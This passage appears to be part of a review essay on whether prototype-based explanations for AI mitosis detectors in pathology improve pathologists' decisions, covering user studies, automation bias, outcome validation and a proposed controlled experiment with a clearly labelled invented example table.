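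The evidence on whether interpretable networks are less accurate is mixed, which makes the dispute harder to settle. GleasonXAI and the clustered version of ProtoPNet did slightly better than the ordinary networks in the same studies. ProtoMIL was slightly less accurate than its best rival on prostate slides, at 91.6% against 93.9%. That loss may be acceptable in return for being able to remove irrelevant evidence, depending on which patients the extra errors affected.

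The stronger objection to built-in prototypes is that they explain only the last step. ProtoPNet's similarities add up exactly to its score, but a conventional network with millions of parameters still determines what counts as similar. AES has the same problem, and its surrogate adds further error, so a built-in method has the advantage on faithfulness alone.

Developers could remove the surrogate's error by using a weighted sum of RBFs as the detector's final layer. The contributions on the screen would then add up to the detector's actual score. The developers would have to retrain the detector and measure its F1 score again. They would probably also need many more prototypes, because one fixed set would have to cover every cell instead of the neighbourhood of a single cell.

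## Whether explanations of this kind help pathologists

Banik and colleagues write in their abstract that AES enhances "transparency, trust, and practical adoption" of AI for finding mitotic figures. Neither that abstract nor the abstract of *Adaptive Example Selection* mentions a test in which a pathologist used AES. A successful test would almost certainly have been mentioned, so the claims about trust and adoption are probably predictions.

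Pathologists' trust in a detector should depend on whether it is right. A display that raises their trust even when it is wrong makes the detector's mistakes harder to catch, so more trust isn't a benefit in itself.

There is good evidence that AI assistance helps pathologists count mitotic figures. But AES only adds an explanation to a detector, so its value is the help it gives beyond the marked cells and their confidence scores. There is much less evidence on whether such explanations provide that extra help.

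### What a detector adds without explanations

The most useful study of computer assistance uses the same kind of tumour as the AES abstract. In *Computer-assisted mitotic count using a deep learning–based algorithm improves interobserver reproducibility* (Bertram, Aubreville and colleagues, 2022), 23 veterinary pathologists counted mitotic figures in slides of 50 mast cell tumours from dogs. Each pathologist went through all the slides three times, at least three days apart. The first time, they chose an area of 2.37 square millimetres themselves and counted without help. The second time, the software chose the area with the most detections. The third time, it also marked the candidates in that area, both mitotic figures and lookalikes, and displayed a confidence score for each.

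To get a reference that didn't depend on opinion alone, the researchers washed the dye out of the slides and stained the same tissue with an antibody that marks dividing cells. This worked for 40 of the 50 tumours.

| | Unaided | Area chosen by software | Area, candidates and scores | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pathologists (1 is perfect) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.92 | |
| Tumours on the correct side of the cut-off | 75.8% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 95% |
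| Precision | | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Recall | | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| F1 | | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.79 between the second and third rounds. The pathologists already had help with the area in the second round, so the rise is not the difference between working alone and working with AI. Some table cells are blank because the unaided pathologists mostly counted in other parts of the tumour.

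Almost all of the improvement came from finding more mitotic figures. Between the two rounds, the pathologists together marked about 8,800 more real figures but only about 400 fewer false ones, and 14 of the 23 marked more false ones than before. This matters for AES because prototypes are meant to help pathologists judge a candidate, not notice it. Some of the extra finds may have been cells the pathologists had seen in the second round and rejected, but the study provides no way to tell those from cells they had overlooked.

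The confidence scores are the part of this display closest to an explanation, and they had the least obvious benefit. Bertram and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Pantanowitz and colleagues, in which pathologists saw the software's detections without scores. Precision rose by 8.8 percentage points in the earlier study and by only 2.3 in the study with scores. The comparison provides no evidence that the scores helped pathologists reject lookalikes. It doesn't show that they did harm either, because the two studies defined a true mitotic figure differently.

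In a survey afterwards, 20 of 21 pathologists said the scores had consciously influenced their decisions, and 17 of those said this happened especially when they were unsure. Many felt the scores had biased them for the worse on difficult cells, which are the ones a pathologist would be most likely to consult AES about.

The software alone had a higher F1 score than all but two of the pathologists it assisted. This makes it hard to test explanations, because if a detector is better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. The detector also had favourable conditions in this study, since its training slides came from the same laboratory and scanner as the test slides.

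*Evaluating AI-Based Mitosis Detection for Breast Carcinoma in Digital Pathology* reports a test closer to routine work on human cancer. Two junior pathologists gave mitotic scores of 1, 2 or 3 to 50 breast cancer slides. Each read half the slides with AI and half without, then swapped the halves several weeks later. The software suggested hotspots and marked the mitotic figures in them, but the pathologists could count elsewhere. Three experts provided the reference scores after meeting to settle the 17 slides they had disagreed on.

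With AI, one pathologist went from 62% to 76% correct and the other from 64% to 78%. Agreement between the two, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.48 to 0.67. The gains all came from tumours with higher scores. On slides with a true score of 1, the pathologists were right 95% of the time with or without AI. On slides with a true score of 3, their accuracy rose from 29% to 67%.

The software changed 8 of one pathologist's scores and 10 of the other's, and each ended up with seven more correct scores, so it made at most one correct score wrong. That is reassuring, but two readers from one hospital are too few to say much about pathologists in general. Several of the researchers also work for Primaa, which developed the software.

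The result is surprising because the detector was poor. On the developers' own test slides it had a recall of 44% and a precision of 28%, so nearly three in four of its detections were wrong according to the labels. It seems to have helped mainly by showing the pathologists the right part of the tumour to count in, which a detector can apparently do even when it is wrong about many single cells. The areas they chose overlapped the detector's hotspots on 80% and 90% of slides with AI, compared with 46% and 62% without.

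AES would not have contributed to that part of the benefit. It might have helped with the false detections, which the researchers describe as possible visual clutter. But four extra images for each detection would add to the clutter unless the pathologist could hide the images.

### What users have made of prototypes

Studies of prototypes in related tasks have mostly asked experts what they thought of the images, which is much easier than measuring whether the images improve decisions.

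*An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues, 2025) applied ProtoPNet to breast tomosynthesis, X-ray imaging that produces a stack of slices through the breast. The network classified lesions as benign or cancerous. Two radiologists rated its prototypes and explanations from 1 to 5.

| What the radiologists rated | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Average |
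|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of five benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Clinical relevance of five malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Whether 22 matches between image and prototype looked similar | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.85 |
| Trust in 22 classifications, given the explanation | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.55 |

These ratings are poor, and the radiologists had no obvious reason to be harsh, since they were very probably co-authors. The malignant prototypes did worst, as in the study of ProtoPNet on breast tissue. The similarity rating is the more worrying one for AES, which shows expert-labelled cells but also relies on a network to measure resemblance.

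The low trust may have been appropriate, because the network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on benign and on cancerous lesions) was only 0.70. To find out whether the explanations were useful, the researchers would need to compare the radiologists' trust in correct classifications with their trust in wrong ones, but they report the ratings only for all 22 classifications together.

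One radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, but added that the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". This interpretation is generous, since the match might just have been bad. A user who assumes that the network sees something people can't will find it hard to reject any explanation.

The survey for *CountXplain* had much better results, but on an easier question. Three experts looked at 24 microscope images in which a red box marked a region resembling one of the network's prototypes. They said whether the box contained a cell or something else, and how hard it was to tell. Agreement averaged 97.25% for cell prototypes and the same for background prototypes. That figure fits 12 images of each kind, with one dissenting answer out of 36 for each.

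So the experts could recognise what the prototypes stood for. However, telling a cell from background is far easier than telling a dividing cell from a dying one, and the experts did not use the prototypes to check a count. A network could have recognisable prototypes and still not help its users tell when it had miscounted.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Controlled experiments that showed people similar images have had mixed or discouraging results. In 2020, Tschandl and colleagues tested several kinds of AI support on 302 people, mostly doctors, who were diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. When the software displayed its probability for each possible diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. When it displayed similar lesions with known diagnoses instead, accuracy did not improve. This suggests that similar images are unlikely to help more than probabilities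 do, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from showing both. The experiment replaced the probabilities with similar images, whereas AES would show the images alongside them.

The same researchers also gave people deliberately wrong probabilities, and even experienced doctors followed them and did worse. A pathologist using AES also sees a confidence score, and a wrong one could mislead them in the same way before they look at any prototypes.

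In 2022, Kim and colleagues directly studied explanations of wrong answers with nearly 1,000 people recruited online. Some of them saw ProtoPNet's explanations of its classifications of bird photographs. People tended to believe the network when they saw an explanation, even when the network was wrong, and the explanations did not differ enough for them to tell its correct answers from its mistakes. A pathologist knows far more about cells than most people know about birds, and would probably reject a bad match more often. But Bertram and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pathologists failed to notice a high proportion of an algorithm's errors in mitosis detection.

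AES may plausibly be less misleading than ProtoPNet because it includes contradicting prototypes. A labelled dying cell that looks just like the candidate gives the pathologist a good reason to reconsider. But this only helps if a contradicting prototype appears when the detector is wrong. If the detector gives a dying cell a score of 0.95, it has probably placed that cell near many mitotic figures in feature space. The closest prototypes may then all be supporting ones, and the display would be at its most persuasive even though the detector is wrong.

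### Patient outcomes as the better test

Some researchers think explaining single outputs is the wrong goal. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors can't rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Medicine already works this way to some extent. Doctors saw that aspirin was effective and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

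The study by Kalsnes and colleagues is a good example of such validation for mitosis detection. They trained their network on images from only 73 breast cancer patients and ran the planned analysis once on each group of patients. Their main result for each group is a hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of relapse, progression or death changes when the density of mitotic figures doubles. In one breast cancer group the hazard ratio for distant recurrence was 1.70, so a patient with four times the density of another would have 1.70² ≈ 2.9 times the rate. In the two colorectal cancer groups the ratios were 1.00 and 0.86, and neither differed significantly from 1.

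The mitotic count is useful in breast cancer and apparently useless in colorectal cancer, which no set of prototypes could have shown. Even if a detector found every mitotic figure in a colorectal tumour and explained each one well, the total would still predict little about the patient's prospects. Qi and colleagues also found that the density their software measured was associated with survival in early breast cancer but predicted it only modestly.

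A pathologist can't tell from results across thousands of patients which of the 30 detections on the screen to doubt. Kalsnes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no expert labels for individual cells in their validation groups, and they offer the patient outcomes as partly making up for this. That is reasonable for the question they asked, but outcomes are insensitive to some errors that matter a great deal in grading.

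Their analysis uses the logarithm of the density, and

log₂(2x) = log₂(x) + 1

If a detector marked every real mitotic figure and exactly one lookalike for each, every patient's density x would double and its base-2 logarithm would go up by 1. The hazard ratio would be the same as for a perfect detector, although half the detections were wrong. In a grading system with fixed cut-offs, a tumour with 6 mitotic figures would be counted as having 12, and its grade might change. Kalsnes and colleagues say that automatic counts need some adaptation before they fit into existing grading systems.

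*Interpretable multiple instance learning for hematologic diagnosis from peripheral blood smears* goes further than this reply and says that medical AI must include explanations to keep patients safe. That claim is too strong without evidence that the explanations lead doctors to catch errors. A pathologist can already see from a confidence score of 0.52 that a cell needs a second look, and the score takes no extra effort to read. Prototypes have to improve on the score, and they can best do so on errors the detector makes with high confidence.

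Validation should still come first. Good explanations don't justify using a detector for a given cancer if nobody has shown that its counts are accurate or useful for that cancer.

### An experiment that would measure the value of AES

The natural test is to give pathologists the same detector, showing all of them the candidate cell, the box and the confidence score, but only some of them the AES prototypes. A third version, with labelled cells picked at random from the same two classes, would be worth adding. If random cells helped as much as the AES prototypes, the benefit would come from having reference images at hand, and a printed chart might work just as well.

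Each pathologist should judge each candidate only once, so that nobody remembers a cell from an earlier round. The version should be assigned at random, with every candidate appearing equally often in every version across the whole group. Bertram and colleagues gave everyone the three levels of help in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their antibody staining would still be a good source of correct answers, because the labels would not depend only on other pathologists' opinions of the same image.

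The test set needs many candidates the detector misclassified, including high-scoring false alarms and real mitotic figures that scored below the threshold. Some should come from a laboratory whose slides were not used to develop the detector. The pathologists should not know how many errors the set contains.

Accuracy alone would not be enough, for the reason given earlier about the 23 pathologists. In an invented example, the detector classifies 150 of 200 candidates correctly and 50 incorrectly.

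| | Score only | Persuasive prototypes | Informative prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 90% | 98% | 94% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy, detector wrong on 50 of 200 | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| Accuracy, detector wrong on 100 of 200 | 70% | 64% | 82% |

The persuasive prototypes make pathologists accept nearly everything. Accuracy goes up slightly in the original test, so the prototypes would look like a small success if accuracy were the only measure. But pathologists now accept 70% of the detector's errors instead of 50%, and if the detector gets worse, for example because the laboratory buys a new scanner, pathologists are less accurate than they would be with the score alone. Researchers should therefore report the share of wrong outputs that pathologists accept and the share of correct outputs that they reject, along with overall accuracy.

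The study would need a fair number of pathologists. If one pathologist judges 50 of the detector's errors and accepts half, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so an improvement of 10 points could easily be luck. Pathologists also differ a lot. In the study of dog tumours, their recall ranged from 0.37 to 0.82 before they saw the candidates. Twenty or so pathologists, each working with all the versions, seems realistic, since 23 completed the much longer task that Bertram and colleagues set.

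The results should also include how long pathologists take. If the prototypes take 10 seconds to read and a slide has 60 candidates, they add 10 minutes per slide, which few laboratories would accept for a small gain in accuracy. Showing them only on request would be quicker, but pathologists would probably ask for them when they were already in doubt, and seldom for the detector's confident errors.
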